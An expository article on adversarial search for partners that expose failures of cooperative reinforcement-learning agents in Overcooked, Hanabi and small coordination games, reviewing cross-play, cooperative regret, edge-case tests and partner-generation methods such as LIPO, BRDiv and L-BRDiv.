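# Adversarial search for partners that break cooperative agents

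## Cooperative agents, their partners and the two test games

A cooperative agent is a program that works on a task with a human or artificial partner and receives the same score as that partner. Researchers mostly build such agents by reinforcement learning, in which a program tries out actions and shifts towards those that bring a higher score. The resulting agent can do very well with the partners it met in training and very badly with a competent partner it has not met. Adversarial partner search looks for these failures by holding the agent fixed and optimising or selecting a partner with which it does badly. The tested agent is also called the victim, ego agent or cooperator.

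Both players share one score, so a partner rewarded for low scores can sabotage the game, and every agent would then fail with it. Telling such partners apart from reasonable ones takes a few ideas from game theory and the rules of Overcooked and Hanabi, the two games used in most of the experiments.

### Shared rewards and self-play

In a two-player game with a shared reward, each player makes an observation and acts, the situation changes, and both players receive the same number of points. A policy is a rule that maps what a player has observed so far to its next action, or to probabilities over actions. If one player follows policy p and the other follows q, their expected score J(p, q) is the average total they would score per game. The score is an average because decks are shuffled and policies may choose at random. The order of p and q can matter, for instance when one player moves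 first.

The standard way to train a team is self-play, in which one training process controls both players and adjusts both policies to maximize J(p, q). This process does not involve partners from outside the team. The self-play score of a policy or a jointly trained team is the score it gets when it plays with itself.

Training only with copies of itself does an agent little harm in competitive games, and this method, self-play, has produced superhuman programs for chess, Go and poker. *The Hanabi Challenge* (Bard, Foerster and colleagues, 2019) explains that when two players compete and one side's gain is the other's loss, all equilibrium strategies are interchangeable, so a program can learn any of them and still have a worst-case guarantee. A shared reward removes the guarantee. *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination* (Carroll, Shah and colleagues, 2019)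 shows the difference with two small game trees. In the competitive one, a planner that assumes a perfect opponent expects 3 points but gets 7 when the opponent makes a mistake. In the cooperative one, the planner tries for 8 points that depend on a good move by its partner, but the partner makes a mistake and both get 1, the worst outcome available.

### Two teams that cannot mix

Cooperation can fail even when the partner makes no mistake. *A New Formalism, Method and Open Issues for Zero-Shot Coordination* (Treutlein, Dennis and colleagues, 2021) describes robots that have to avoid each other by swerving left or right. In its simplest form, this is a one-move game with two actions per player. If both robots swerve to their own right, or both to their own left, they pass safely and score 1. If they choose differently, they collide and score 0.

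Self-play solves this game perfectly by settling on either left or right, depending on chance in the training run. Suppose team L has settled on left and team R on right. Each team always scores 1, but if we put one robot from each team in the same corridor, they collide every time. A cross-play score is the score of policies from separate training runs when they are paired. These scores are usually shown in a cross-play matrix, with one row and one column for each trained policy.

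| | Partner from team L | Partner from team R |
|---|---|---|
| Robot from team L | 1 | 0 |
| Robot from team R | 0 | 1 |

The diagonal of the matrix holds the self-play scores, and the other entries hold the cross-play scores. *Is Inter-Seed Cross-Play Enough?* (Wolski, Hoernle and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual summary, which is the mean of the diagonal minus the mean of the other entries. A small difference means that the agents coordinate with agents from other training runs about as well as with themselves. Here the difference is 1, the largest possible. Over many training runs it would shrink to about a half, because two runs settle on the same side half the time.

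"Swerve left" is a convention, which *Diverse Conventions for Human-AI Collaboration* (Sarkar, Shih and Sadigh, 2023) defines as an arbitrary solution to a recurring coordination problem. It works if the partner follows it too. A robot from team L is an incompatible partner for a robot from team R, meaning that it does well with its own team but badly with the agent it is paired with, even though it isn't defective.

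### Best response and regret

A low score alone does not show which robot is at fault. Suppose a third robot always drives straight ahead, in a corridor so narrow that this always ends in a collision. A robot from team R scores 0 both with this robot and with a robot from team L, but it could have scored higher with the robot from team L.

The best response to a partner q is the policy that scores highest with q. The best response to a left-swerving robot is to swerve left, for a score of 1. Wang, Nativi and colleagues (2025), in *ROTATE*, define the cooperative regret of an agent p with a partner q as the best response's score with q minus p's own:

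regret(p, q) = J(best response to q, q) − J(p, q)

For a tested agent that always swerves right, the numbers come out as follows.

| Partner | Score of the tested agent | Score of the best response | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swerves right | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Swerves left | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Drives straight | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A search for the lowest score cannot distinguish between the last two partners. A search for the highest regret picks the left-swerving one, which is the informative failure. However, high regret does not rule out sabotage. In a game with more than one move, a partner can use its first action as a handshake to detect whether it is playing with its own kind, then sabotage the game if it is not. That partner also causes high regret because its best-response score is high.

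High regret with some partner also does not prove that the tested agent is badly designed. In the corridor, no policy has zero regret with both the left-swerving and the right-swerving robot. An agent that tosses a coin scores a half on average with each, so its regret is a half with each. Wang and colleagues make the same point with two agents that must fetch different objects, and conclude that the realistic aim is to make the worst regret small. Longer games allow lower regret. If the same two robots met ten times, an agent could begin with right, watch what the other does and copy it from then on. It would lose one point out of ten with the left-swerving robot and none with the other. Many cooperative agents therefore choose their actions based on the whole history of play, which reveals the partner's convention.

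In a real game, the first term of the regret, the best-response score, has to be estimated because no one can compute an exact best response. Researchers usually train a fresh agent with that one partner and record its score. *JaxAHT* (2026), a software library and benchmark for this field, includes such estimates for every partner in its test set. It divides the tested agent's score by the best response's instead of subtracting, so that a weak partner does not count against the agent. The benchmark study also found that training from scratch often underestimates the best-response score, which makes the regret too low by the same amount.

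### Overcooked

Most researchers use Carroll and colleagues' simplified version of the video game Overcooked. Two cooks move on a small grid. They have to put three onions into a pot, wait 20 time steps for the soup to cook, pour it into a dish and carry it to the serving counter. Each delivery gives both players 20 points. A cook has six actions: up, down, left, right, stay put, and "interact", whose effect depends on what the cook is facing. In Carroll and colleagues' experiments, a game lasts 400 steps, so one pot can yield fewer than 20 soups, or under 400 points. According to *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased* (2023), each player observes the whole layout, the items on counters and in pots, and both players' positions. Neither player can see what the other intends to do.

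The floor plan, or layout, determines what there is to coordinate. Five are standard:

- Cramped Room is a tight shared space with a single pot, where the main problem is bumping into each other.
- Asymmetric Advantages gives the cooks separate kitchens, one better placed for loading onions and the other for delivering soup.
- Coordination Ring is a loop in which the cooks block each other unless they circulate compatibly.
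- Forced Coordination puts a barrier between the cooks. As *MARS-RA* (2026) describes it, the left side has the onions and plates and the right side has the cooking facilities, so neither cook can deliver a soup alone.
- Counter Circuit is a larger ring around a central counter. Carrying onions all the way round works, but passing them across the counter is faster.

These differences affect partner search. In Forced Coordination, a partner that stands still brings the score to 0 whatever the tested agent does, which is the same problem as with the straight-driving robot. In Counter Circuit, the two players' conventions can actually conflict. For example, an agent may wait by the pot for onions to be passed over the counter while its partner carries them around it. Sarkar and colleagues give a simpler example, in which a cook whose training partner always brought onions from the right may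 not react properly when a human brings them from the left.

Carroll and colleagues measured how much this hurts performance. For each layout, they recorded about 16 games between humans and trained a network to imitate the players. Agents trained by self-play did very well with themselves but far worse with this human stand-in, and they struggled even to match a plain imitation of human play. Some of that drop was unavoidable because the stand-in played imperfectly. To find out how much, the researchers trained another agent directly with the stand-in as an estimated best response. It scored lower than the self-play agents did with themselves, but well above what they scored with the stand-in. The gap between its score and theirs with the stand-in is regret, and it was large. Tests with real people showed the same pattern, though less strongly.

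### Two-player Hanabi

Hanabi is a card game in which the players hold their cards facing outwards, so each sees the partner's hand but not their own. Bard and colleagues proposed it as a test for AI and described the full rules. The deck has 50 cards in five colours. Each colour has three 1s, two each of the 2s, 3s and 4s, and one 5. In a two-player game, each player holds five cards. The players work together to build one stack per colour, in order from 1 to 5.

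On each turn, a player gives a hint, discards a card or plays a card. To give a hint, the player names a colour or a rank and points out all the partner's cards that match, which uses one of eight hint tokens. A player who discards a card recovers a token and draws a new card. A played card is added to its stack if it is the next one needed. Otherwise, the team loses the card and one of its three lives. The game ends when all five stacks are complete, when the team loses its third life, or one round after the deck runs out. The team scores a point for every card on the stacks, up to 25, but scores 0 if it has lost all three lives. Some researchers instead let a team that has lost all its lives keep its points, which makes scores from different papers hard to compare.

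Bard and colleagues calculate that a team can give at most 29 hints in a game, too few to tell the players both the colour and the rank of all 25 cards they need to play. Good teams therefore use hints to convey more than their literal content. Cui, Lupu and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Diversity in Hanabi*, explain how self-play produces such meanings by accident. Early in training, an agent happens to take some action X more often when its partner holds a playable card. The partner, which trains alongside it, learns to treat X as a sign of a playable card, plays the card and earns a point. That point reinforces the habit in both agents, even if X reveals nothing about the card under the rules.

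Other training runs settle on other arbitrary conventions, and these can conflict badly. Hu, Lerer and colleagues (2020), in *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination*, found a pair in which one agent hinted a certain colour to mean "discard your first card" and the other read the hint as "play your second card". They trained twelve agents by one self-play method, with four network designs and three random seeds (the numbers that fix the chance events of a training run). The average self-play score was 23.97 and the average cross-play score was 2.52. Bard and colleagues had seen the same pattern with other learning methods. Scores were 20 or more on the diagonal of the matrix and much lower everywhere else, with some rows close to zero.

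Agents that cooperate well with agents differing from them only in the random seed may still fail with strangers. Hu and colleagues asked 20 members of a board game club to play with a self-play agent that had scored 20.99 in this kind of cross-play. It averaged 9.15 with the club members, even though points scored in lost games still counted. An agent trained by other-play averaged 15.75. Other-play is a variant of self-play that randomly relabels the card colours for each player so that no convention can depend on a particular colour.

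### Playing with strangers

Two research problems concern agents that avoid this. *A Survey of Ad Hoc Teamwork Research* (Mirsky, Carlucho and colleagues, 2022) describes ad hoc teamwork as the problem of creating an agent that can work toward a common goal with capable teammates it has never met, without agreeing on anything beforehand or controlling how they behave. Zero-shot coordination is the problem of finding a training method that several developers could each run on their own to produce agents that work together at first meeting. Mirsky and colleagues treat it as a special case of ad hoc teamwork, but the two can call for different behaviour. Hu and colleagues illustrate this with a game in which two players choose from ten levers and score only if they pull the same one. Nine levers are worth 1 point and the tenth is worth 0.9. As Treutlein and colleagues observe, the best ad hoc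 agent for a population of self-play partners picks at random among the nine, because those partners pull one of the nine, and it matches its partner about once in nine tries. The best agent for zero-shot coordination pulls the tenth lever, expecting the other developer's agent to do the same, and scores 0.9 every time.

Tests of zero-shot coordination usually pair agents trained by the same method from different random seeds. Wolski and colleagues checked whether agents from separately written implementations of the same method would coordinate less well. In the cooperative game Yokai they found almost no difference, with 4.85 points across implementations and 4.89 within them, though they tried only one method and one game. Tests of ad hoc teamwork pair the agent with held-out partners, which it did not meet in training, and normally report the mean score over all of them, weighted equally.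 For Hanabi, Bard and colleagues recommended playing at least 1,000 games with each held-out partner and showing the agent ten of the partner's self-play games before each one. More games make the average more precise but don't add partners, and Cui and colleagues warn that a pool with too few partners, or partners that are too similar, can give a misleading measure of how well an agent coordinates.

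## What an average over held-out partners hides: edge-case tests in Overcooked

Suppose an agent plays with ten held-out partners. Nine follow the convention it learned in training, and it scores 100 with each of them. The tenth follows another convention, and the score is 0, so the mean is 90. A second agent that scores 90 with all ten partners has the same mean, but it is safer for anyone who might be the tenth partner. The lowest score distinguishes the two agents, since it is 0 for the first and 90 for the second.

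This only works if the tenth partner is in the pool. Without it, the first agent scores 100 with all nine partners, and no statistic computed from those scores, whether the mean, the minimum or the variation between partners, can reveal the failure. Someone has to think of the missing partner, find it or train it.

### Writing the missing cases by hand

Knott, Carroll and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Collaborative Agents*, devised the missing test cases by hand. They had tried testing their Overcooked agents with real people, whose play varied so much that a clear result would have needed a huge sample. They also saw no workable way to automate the search for bad partners, because an unrestricted adversary could bring every score to 0 by blocking the serving counter, while a restricted one might not resemble real people. So they borrowed the unit test from software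 engineering, where a programmer specifies an unusual input and the output that a correct program should give.

Each of their tests sets up a kitchen in a particular state, with a partner that behaves in a particular way, and the agent passes if it does the right thing within a time limit. There are ten kinds of situation:

| Type of test | Situation | Correct response |
|---|---|---|
| State | A finished soup is on a counter | Pick it up and deliver it |
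| State | An onion or dish that the agent needs is on a counter | Pick it up |
| State | The agent is holding the wrong object | Put it down |
| State | The agent starts in an unlikely place | Play on as normal |
| State | An unusual number of objects are on the counters | Play on as normal |
| Partner | The partner blocks the dispenser that the agent needs | Take the object from a counter instead |
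| Partner | Both hold the same object and the partner is closer to using it | Put it down |
| Partner | The agent is in the partner's way | Move |
| Partner, with memory | The partner stands still | Take over its tasks |
| Partner, with memory | The partner acts at random | Take over its tasks |

The right response depends on the partner in a partner test but not in a state test. Memory tests cover cases where the agent can't determine the right response from a single observation of the kitchen. For example, a partner who has left the keyboard looks at first like one who is pausing to think.

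Knott and colleagues turned each situation into one or two concrete cases in which the right move would be obvious to a human. They made several versions of each case, with slightly different starting positions, because irrelevant details can change what a trained agent does. To find more cases, they watched trained agents play and played strangely with them. They checked the tests by running them on a hand-written planning program, which passed 86% of the state tests, 95% of the partner tests and 75% of the memory tests. They took these scores as evidence that the tests capture sensible behaviour. But the program has almost no memory, so most of the memory tests evidently don't require much memory.

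None of the trained agents scored above 65% on the edge-case tests. Knott and colleagues had trained them by reinforcement learning in four new kitchens, each agent with one or more stand-ins for a human partner. Some stand-ins were networks that imitated recorded human games, and others were planning programs with human weaknesses such as slowness and pauses for thought. Some agents also started their training games from states taken from games between humans. The researchers compared the test results with each agent's mean score over 20 held-out partners, ten imitation networks and ten planners.

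The two measures often disagreed:

- Starting from human game states raised the test results. It left the mean score unchanged for agents that trained with imitation networks and lowered it for agents that trained with planners.
- With ordinary starts, an agent that trained with a single planner passed more state tests than one that trained with a single imitation network. Their mean scores were almost identical.
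- Training with a mixture of imitation networks and planners raised the mean score a lot compared with imitation networks alone, but the test results stayed about the same. The likely reason is that the held-out pool was itself half imitation networks and half planners.

The measures agreed in other cases. For example, a population of imitation networks was better than a single one on both. Knott and colleagues called their conclusions about training methods preliminary, and warned that even a perfect test score would not show that an agent is robust.

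The researchers excluded situations from the suite if the right response was ambiguous. In one of their tests, the pot needs an onion and the partner is already holding a dish, so the agent should fetch the onion. If the partner were holding nothing, fetching either object could be right, depending on how the partner likes to play. The ambiguous situations are the ones in which two conventions can conflict, and without them the tests mostly cover odd states and idle or obstructive partners.

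Knott and colleagues also recommended training in many different kitchens, because each of their agents had trained in only one. *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination* (2026) aims for variety in both partners and kitchens, and reports average scores for each of the five standard layouts. Most of the methods in the following sections replace the hand-written partner with one that an algorithm trains or selects.

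### Partners made by the same recipe

An easy way to get held-out partners is to repeat the agent's own training with a new random seed, or to keep copies of its training partner from earlier stages. Khoshnazar, Degany and colleagues (2026) show how misleading such partners can be in *When Will You Hand It Over?* They ran training twice in a simulation where a humanoid robot learns to take a half-kilogram parcel from a giver's hand. The robot and giver train together for nearly the same reward, and the robot also meets frozen earlier copies of the giver. A handover succeeds if the robot ends up holding the parcel alone, without dropping it, letting it slip or pressing too hard on the giver's hand.

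| Giver | Success, run 1 | Success, run 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Its own training partner | 95.0% | 89.5% |
| The giver from the other run | 96.0% | 79.5% |
| Scripted givers that it never met in training | 30.5% | 30.5% |
| Its own training partner, starting one second late | 6.0% | 33.5% |

Khoshnazar and colleagues conclude that testing with earlier copies and with givers from other runs overstates robustness by a factor of three. The ratios for the other run's giver, 3.1 and 2.6, support this. The researchers don't report a success rate with the earlier copies, but they found that these copies had the same timing as the final giver. The factor also depends on the choice of strangers, since success rose to 80% and 65% when the scripted givers started early, moved fast and never hesitated.

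The main cause was timing. Delay reduced the reward for both sides, so the giver always started at once, and the robot learned to reach for where the parcel would be about a second later. With a late giver, the robot in the first run met the parcel 30 cm from the intended point instead of 9 cm, with its hand already partly closed. It got a stable grasp in 13% of attempts instead of 99%.

The researchers then continued training, but held the giver still for a random time of up to one second in each game. Success with the scripted strangers rose to about 80% in both runs, compared with 35% and 41% after the same amount of extra training without delays. The robot still failed with one kind of stranger, a giver that pulls back and ends the exchange if the robot shifts the parcel by over 3 cm too early. Success with this giver was 2% in one run and 0% in the other. The researchers report it separately,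 and a mean over the other strangers would not show the problem.

New random seeds don't guarantee new conventions. In *POPGEN*, Teiletche, Ryu and colleagues (2026) used a game in which two agents score only if they meet at one of four equally good landmarks. They trained five pools of four self-play policies and recorded where each policy met its own copy. The pools covered 2.8 of the four landmarks on average. One pool covered all four, while in another all four policies chose the same landmark.

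Chance alone explains this result, which the researchers call collapse. Four independent picks among four equally likely landmarks cover 2.7 of them on average and miss at least one about nine times in ten. A larger pool would mostly solve this. Overcooked was different because the seeds shared a bias. All 20 self-play policies spent most of their effort on onions and almost none on serving. An agent trained with such partners rarely has to fetch an onion itself, and more seeds would probably not change that.

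The main counter-evidence comes from Wolski and colleagues. Their comparison in Yokai suggests that, at least for other-play, ordinary cross-play between seeds is a reasonable substitute for testing across implementations. They built 22 versions of the training program, varying details such as the network type and learning-rate schedule, and trained eight seeds of each. They dropped the 11 versions with low self-play scores so that incompetent partners would not distort the comparison. This filter seems fair, since a developer would probably notice a poor self-play score before releasing an agent.

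This result is compatible with the handover study, where the robot also did well with the giver from the other run. The studies differ in who the unfamiliar partner will be. Zero-shot coordination assumes that the other developer uses the same training method, so a partner from another seed is a fair test. A robot that takes parcels from people can't rely on that assumption.

### One partner can make or break the mean

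Teiletche and colleagues also tested agents with partners of a very different kind, four scripted cooks who each do only part of the work in Overcooked. They compared several ways of building a training pool. One pool consisted of self-play policies. Another came from CoMeDi, Sarkar and colleagues' method of training incompatible partners. For PopGen, their own method, a language model described different ways to play and then wrote a program for each. The scores, averaged over five training runs, were:

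| Held-out partner | Self-play pool | CoMeDi pool | PopGen pool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only loads the pot | 12 | 11 | 36 |
| Only fetches dishes and serves | 0 | 141 | 53 |
| Loads and starts the pot, never serves | 242 | 81 | 341 |
| Waits for the soup, then serves | 0 | 112 | 53 |
| Mean over the four | 63 | 86 | 121 |
| Lowest score in each run, averaged | 0 | 11 | 31 |

Nearly all of the self-play agent's mean of 63 comes from one partner. It scored zero with two others, although the CoMeDi agent scored 141 and 112 with the same cooks. The best score that any agent achieves with a partner is a lower bound on the best-response score, so the self-play agent's regret with these two partners is at least 141 and 112. No agent scored more than 36 with the cook that only loads the pot, and without an estimate of the best-response score, we can't tell whether the agents played poorly or the cook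 makes higher scores impossible.

Two methods can also have similar means but very different lowest scores. In the landmark game, two of the training methods had means of 1.45 and 1.56 out of 2, but their lowest scores averaged 0.62 and 1.40. But the lowest score is a noisy measure. For PopGen in Overcooked, its standard deviation over the five runs was 45, larger than its average of 31. It is also the lowest score among only four cooks, and a fifth could do worse.

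*From Single-Agent Self-Discovery to Multi-Agent Adaptation* (Luo and Li, 2026) tests agents with ten held-out partners in Cramped Room. Its main example, an agent trained with MAPPO, a standard method for training teams, scored 18.49 with its own team and averaged 2.99 with the ten. Luo and Li blame rigid conventions for the drop, because the agent and its partner collided or blocked each other in 28% of time steps, up from 10% before training. They also report how much training changed the score with each type of partner. Multiplying each change by that type's share of the pool gives its effect on the mean.

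| Type of partner | Number | Change in score | Effect on the mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scripted | 2 | −51.98 | −10.40 |
| Trained by reinforcement learning | 4 | +1.65 | +0.66 |
| Trained to imitate recorded play | 4 | −0.20 | −0.08 |

The whole fall comes from the two scripted partners. They can cook and serve without help, so the untrained agent scored about 63 with them while contributing very little. After training, it scored 11.48 with them, probably because it got in their way. With the other eight partners, the trained agent averaged less than 1 point, and an agent trained by the study's other main method, a learned update rule called Disco103, did no better. Those eight partners had only brief training, so they probably cook too poorly to be a useful test of the agent paired with them.

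Luo and Li stress that the Disco103 agent averaged 9.96 with the ten partners, more than three times the MAPPO agent's score. But it scored only 2.81 with its own team. Before training, both agents had averaged about 13 with the ten partners, so this mean would rank the untrained agents above both trained ones. The MAPPO agent was also weak, since its 18.49 points are less than one 20-point soup per game. The study shows how the choice of partners shapes a mean, but it is less informative about how skilled agents fail.

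### Incompetent partner, unfamiliar state or incompatible convention

A low score can have at least three causes, and each calls for a different check.

No agent does well with an incompetent partner. Wolski and colleagues dropped partners with low self-play scores, which removes many incompetent partners but can also remove useful ones. Two copies of the cook who only fetches dishes and serves would never make a soup, yet this cook scored 141 with the CoMeDi agent. An estimate of the best-response score is therefore a better check than the partner's self-play score.

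If an agent fails because it is in a state it never met in training, then more varied training should help, even with the same partner. This happened in the handover study, which included a version of the extra training in which the giver never changed. The robot then succeeded with this giver in 95% and 90.5% of handovers when it started a second late, and in about 90% when it started on time. Khoshnazar and colleagues call the original timing a convention, and in a sense it was, but a single policy could handle both kinds of giver. OvercookedV2, which introduces a later version of the game, argues that unfamiliar states also explain much of the failure in the original kitchens between agents that had not trained together.

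Incompatible conventions can cause failure even when the partner is competent and the agent knows the states, as with the swerving robots. Watching the partner helps. In the landmark game, an agent can see where its partner is heading and follow it, and the PopGen agent averaged 1.41 out of 2 with its worst partner. But an unfamiliar hint in Hanabi reveals much less about the partner's intent. Testing for this failure requires partners that play well with each other but follow a different convention from the agent's. Training with independent seeds produces such partners only by chance, so some researchers deliberately train partners to be incompatible.

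## Partners trained to be incompatible with one another: LIPO and L-BRDiv

The simplest search for a bad partner comes from competitive games. In 2019, Adam Gleave and colleagues fixed the policy of one simulated humanoid robot in contests such as sumo and used reinforcement learning to train an opponent to beat it. The trained opponents often won by making odd movements that disrupted the fixed robot's behavior, without being good at the contest themselves. In principle, the same method works in a cooperative game: hold the tested agent p fixed and train a partner q to minimize the shared score J(p, q), using the negative of that score as its reward.

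### Why a shared reward invites sabotage

In a contest, the outcome of this search depends on how good the fixed player is. If a trained opponent pushes the player below the level an equilibrium strategy guarantees, such as winning half the games in a symmetric contest, the player has a weakness.

In a cooperative game, a partner rewarded for low shared scores can usually hold the team to 0 or close to it, because the partner controls something the team can't do without. A cook can block the serving counter, as Knott and colleagues pointed out, and a Hanabi player can throw away all three lives. A perfect agent and an untrained one then get about the same score, so the search can't tell them apart.

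Lauffer, Shah and colleagues, in *Robust and Diverse Multi-Agent Learning via Rational Policy Gradient*, call this self-sabotage. They say it is why adversarial optimisation has succeeded mainly in zero-sum games, where one side's gain is the other's loss. A partner that sabotages the game is also useless for training, because an agent that scores 0 whatever it does has nothing to learn from.

In kitchens where each cook can make soup alone, a partner can't sabotage the task completely, so the lowest score reflects how well the tested agent works while its partner gets in the way. That is useful to know, but we learn little about conventions from it.

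### LIPO: good with your own team, bad with the others

Charakorn, Manoonpong and Dilokthanakul (2023), in *Generating Diverse Cooperative Agents by Learning Incompatible Policies*, require the partner to be competent. Their method, LIPO, trains two-player teams. Team A gets credit for its self-play score and pays a penalty for its cross-play score with another team B:

J(A, A) − λ J(A, B)

The positive number λ sets the weight of the penalty. If team B swerves left in the example of two robots in a corridor, team A gets 1 − λ for also swerving left, 0 for driving straight and 1 for swerving right. Swerving right is best for every λ. Driving straight scores 0 because it fails with A's own teammate too.

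When B consists of copies of the tested agent and λ is 1, this objective is a lower bound on the tested agent's regret (averaged over the two seats, if the players have different roles). The bound holds because the best response to a player from A scores at least as much with that player as the player's own teammate does. Raising the objective therefore finds a partner with which the tested agent scores less than the partner's own teammate does.

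Charakorn and colleagues used the objective to build a varied population, without any particular tested agent in mind. Their poster on the method gives the version for a population, in which all teams train at the same time and each pays for its cross-play score with the most compatible of the others:

J(A, A) − λ × (the highest J(A, B) over all other teams B)

Because the penalty depends on a team's highest cross-play score, a team that copied one of seven others and was incompatible with the remaining six would receive the full penalty, even though its average cross-play score would be low.

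Earlier methods encouraged variety by rewarding teams for taking different actions or reaching different states. Charakorn and colleagues object that these measures ignore the task's goal, so the teams may learn only variations of one solution, such as different routes to the same pot. They prove that incompatible policies can't be similar. If two policies choose each action with nearly the same probability in every situation, swapping one for the other hardly changes the score. So two teams that do well alone and badly when mixed must behave differently somewhere.

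Two policies can look very different and still work together perfectly. The cross-play penalty doesn't produce that kind of variety, so Charakorn and colleagues added a term for it. Each player receives a random number z, and a separate network predicts z from the player's observations and action probabilities. The policy gets a higher reward when the prediction is correct, so different values of z come to produce recognisably different behaviour. Charakorn and colleagues tested this in a landmark game like the one Teiletche and colleagues used. A population of four teams found all four landmarks with or without the extra term, but the term made their routes more varied.

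In the landmark game and a one-move matrix game, LIPO found more of the possible solutions than the methods it was up against, including solutions worth fewer points. The larger test was a version of Overcooked with several recipes, made from lettuce, onion, tomato and carrot. Charakorn and colleagues describe the eight teams from a single run:

| Preferred dish | Number of teams |
|---|---|
| Tomato and carrot salad | 2 |
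| Chopped lettuce | 2 |
| Tomato and lettuce salad | 1 |
| Chopped onion | 1 |
| Chopped lettuce or chopped tomato | 1 |
| Any dish with a single ingredient | 1 |

The eight teams have six different preferences between them. Teams with the same preference may still follow different conventions, because they can divide the work of making the same salad differently, but the list of dishes doesn't show whether they do. Charakorn and colleagues then trained generalists, single agents that play with every team in a population and have to adapt to each. They report that LIPO's populations made these generalists more robust.

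### What the penalty teaches a team to do to strangers

In a game with more than one move, a team can raise its LIPO score by using a handshake to detect strangers and sabotaging the game only with them. Its self-play score stays high and its cross-play score drops to zero, so it counts as perfectly incompatible with everyone else. LIPO removes teams that sabotage every game but still rewards sabotage that depends on who the partner is.

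Charakorn and colleagues warned that LIPO agents have an incentive to act adversarially towards anyone who behaves differently, and might be unsuitable for playing with humans because they would refuse to conform. They expected a generalist trained with these agents to learn to go along with whatever its partner was doing. That is plausible if the partner's convention is visible, but if the partner cooperates only after a secret signal, the generalist has to find the signal by luck.

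Follow-up work supports part of this worry. *Diversity Is Not All You Need* (Charakorn, 2024) found that minimising cross-play produces partners that are diverse and specialised but also overfit, meaning roughly that they fail even with a generalist that should be able to play with anyone. The paper proposes training new partners that learn the specialised behaviour without the overfitting. Generalists trained with these new partners were more robust than those trained with the originals.

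The population objective also requires many games, because every team has to play with every other, which makes 28 pairs for eight teams. *Efficient Generation Of Diverse Cooperative Agents With World Models* proposes XPM-WM, a method that replaces many of the real games with games simulated by a learned model of the environment.

### Best-response diversity

A varied set of partners can still teach an agent very little. *Generating Teammates for Training Robust Ad Hoc Teamwork Agents via Best-Response Diversity* (Rahman, Fosong and colleagues, 2022) gives an example with two landmarks, A and B, where several partners go to A by very different routes. An agent trained with them learns to always go to A, and fails with any partner that heads for B. The paper calls the differences between these partners superficial, because the same best response works for all of them. Two partners that move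 almost identically but end up at different landmarks would be more useful.

Their method, BRDiv, trains K partners together with K agents, one for each partner, and each agent learns to be the best response to its own partner. The results go into a matrix C, where C(i, j) is the score of partner i with the agent meant for partner j. BRDiv then maximises three sums:

- the scores on the diagonal, C(i, i);
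- the differences C(i, i) − C(i, j) for all pairs with i ≠ j;
- the differences C(i, i) − C(j, i) for the same pairs.

In the sum of these terms, each diagonal score has weight 2K − 1 and every other score has weight −2. With four partners, the weights are 7 and −2. A low score between a partner and its own agent therefore lowers the total a lot, which discourages partners that no agent could play with.

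Rahman and colleagues tested BRDiv in three small games. In one, two players had to reach the same corner of a grid. In another, they collected objects that neither could pick up alone, and in the third they made a dish of chopped tomatoes and blended carrots. The researchers generated four, six and eight partners for these games respectively, trained an agent with each set and paired it with strangers. These agents did better with near-optimal strangers than agents trained with partners from methods that reward different actions or different paths through the game. This result doesn't show how the agents do with less skilled strangers.

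### Minimum coverage sets

BRDiv rewards large differences between partners, which aren't quite what an agent needs. *Minimum Coverage Sets for Training Robust Ad Hoc Teamwork Agents* (Rahman, Cui and Stone, 2023) starts from the policies a perfectly adaptable agent would need. A coverage set is a set of policies that contains a best response to every possible partner. It is a minimum coverage set if removing any policy would leave some partner without a best response. In the corridor, "swerve left" and "swerve right" form such a set. An agent that can play every policy in the set and can tell which one its partner calls for loses points only while it is finding out. Training this agent requires at least one partner for each policy in the set.

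The following game shows how a penalty on cross-play can miss some of these partners. Two players each walk to a corner of a grid, without information about where the other is going, and score according to the two corners they reach:

| | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 0 | 6 | 6 |
| B | 0 | 10 | 6 | 6 |
| C | 6 | 6 | 8 | 0 |
| D | 6 | 6 | 0 | 8 |

The minimum coverage set has four policies, one for each corner. An agent that has learned only A and B scores 6 with a partner that goes to C, when it could have scored 8. But C scores 6 with both A and B, so adding a team that goes to C raises the total cross-play score. Rahman and colleagues compare a population with one team for each corner and a population that has two teams for A, two for B and none for C or D. In their comparison, α is the weight on cross-play:

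| | One team per corner | Two for A, two for B |
|---|---|---|
| Sum of self-play scores | 36 | 40 |
| Sum of cross-play scores | 48 | 40 |
| BRDiv objective | 36 + 120α | 40 + 160α |
| LIPO objective | 36 − 48α | 40 − 40α |

The population with duplicates has higher self-play scores and lower cross-play scores than the population that covers all four corners, so it does better on both objectives for every positive α.

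For LIPO, however, this depends on how one adds up the penalty. Rahman and colleagues sum the cross-play scores over all pairs. Under the rule in Charakorn and colleagues' poster, each team is penalized only for its cross-play score with its most compatible rival. That score is 6 for every team in the first population and 10 for every team in the second, so the totals are 36 − 24λ and 40 − 40λ, and the population with all four corners scores higher whenever λ is greater than a quarter. The example is a sound objection to BRDiv and to the summed penalty, but it doesn't rule out LIPO in its original form.

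### L-BRDiv

The alternative proposed by Rahman, Cui and Stone is L-BRDiv. It maximises the sum of the diagonal scores, C(1, 1) + … + C(K, K), subject to two conditions for every pair i ≠ j:

C(i, j) + τ ≤ C(i, i)

C(j, i) + τ ≤ C(i, i)

Each partner must score higher with its own agent than with any other agent by at least a margin τ, and each agent must do the same with its own partner. The experiments used values of τ between 0.1 and 1, and the corner game used 0.5. The population with one team per corner satisfies these conditions because its smallest gap is 8 − 6 = 2. The duplicates violate them because the gap between two identical teams is 0. Once a gap exceeds τ, widening it has no further benefit, so a useful convention is no longer penalized for being fairly compatible with others.

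Rahman and colleagues use Lagrange multipliers to train neural networks under these conditions. Each condition has its own non-negative weight. The weight grows while the policies violate the condition, which pushes them harder to satisfy it, and shrinks towards zero when they satisfy it. BRDiv and LIPO instead use one fixed weight for all pairs, which the researcher has to choose. Rahman and colleagues tried five values for each of these two methods, then adjusted the best one. LIPO mostly needed small values, because larger ones produced teams whose own members couldn't cooperate with each other.

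The three methods were compared in four small games, with four training runs each, and the resulting agents were tested with hand-written partners. The corner games had 15 of these partners, including one that always goes to the nearest corner and one that goes to corner A 55% of the time.

| Game | Policies in the minimum coverage set | Found by L-BRDiv | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeated matrix game | 3 | 3 | L-BRDiv better than both |
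| Corner game, equal corners | 4 | 4 | BRDiv slightly better, within the margin of error |
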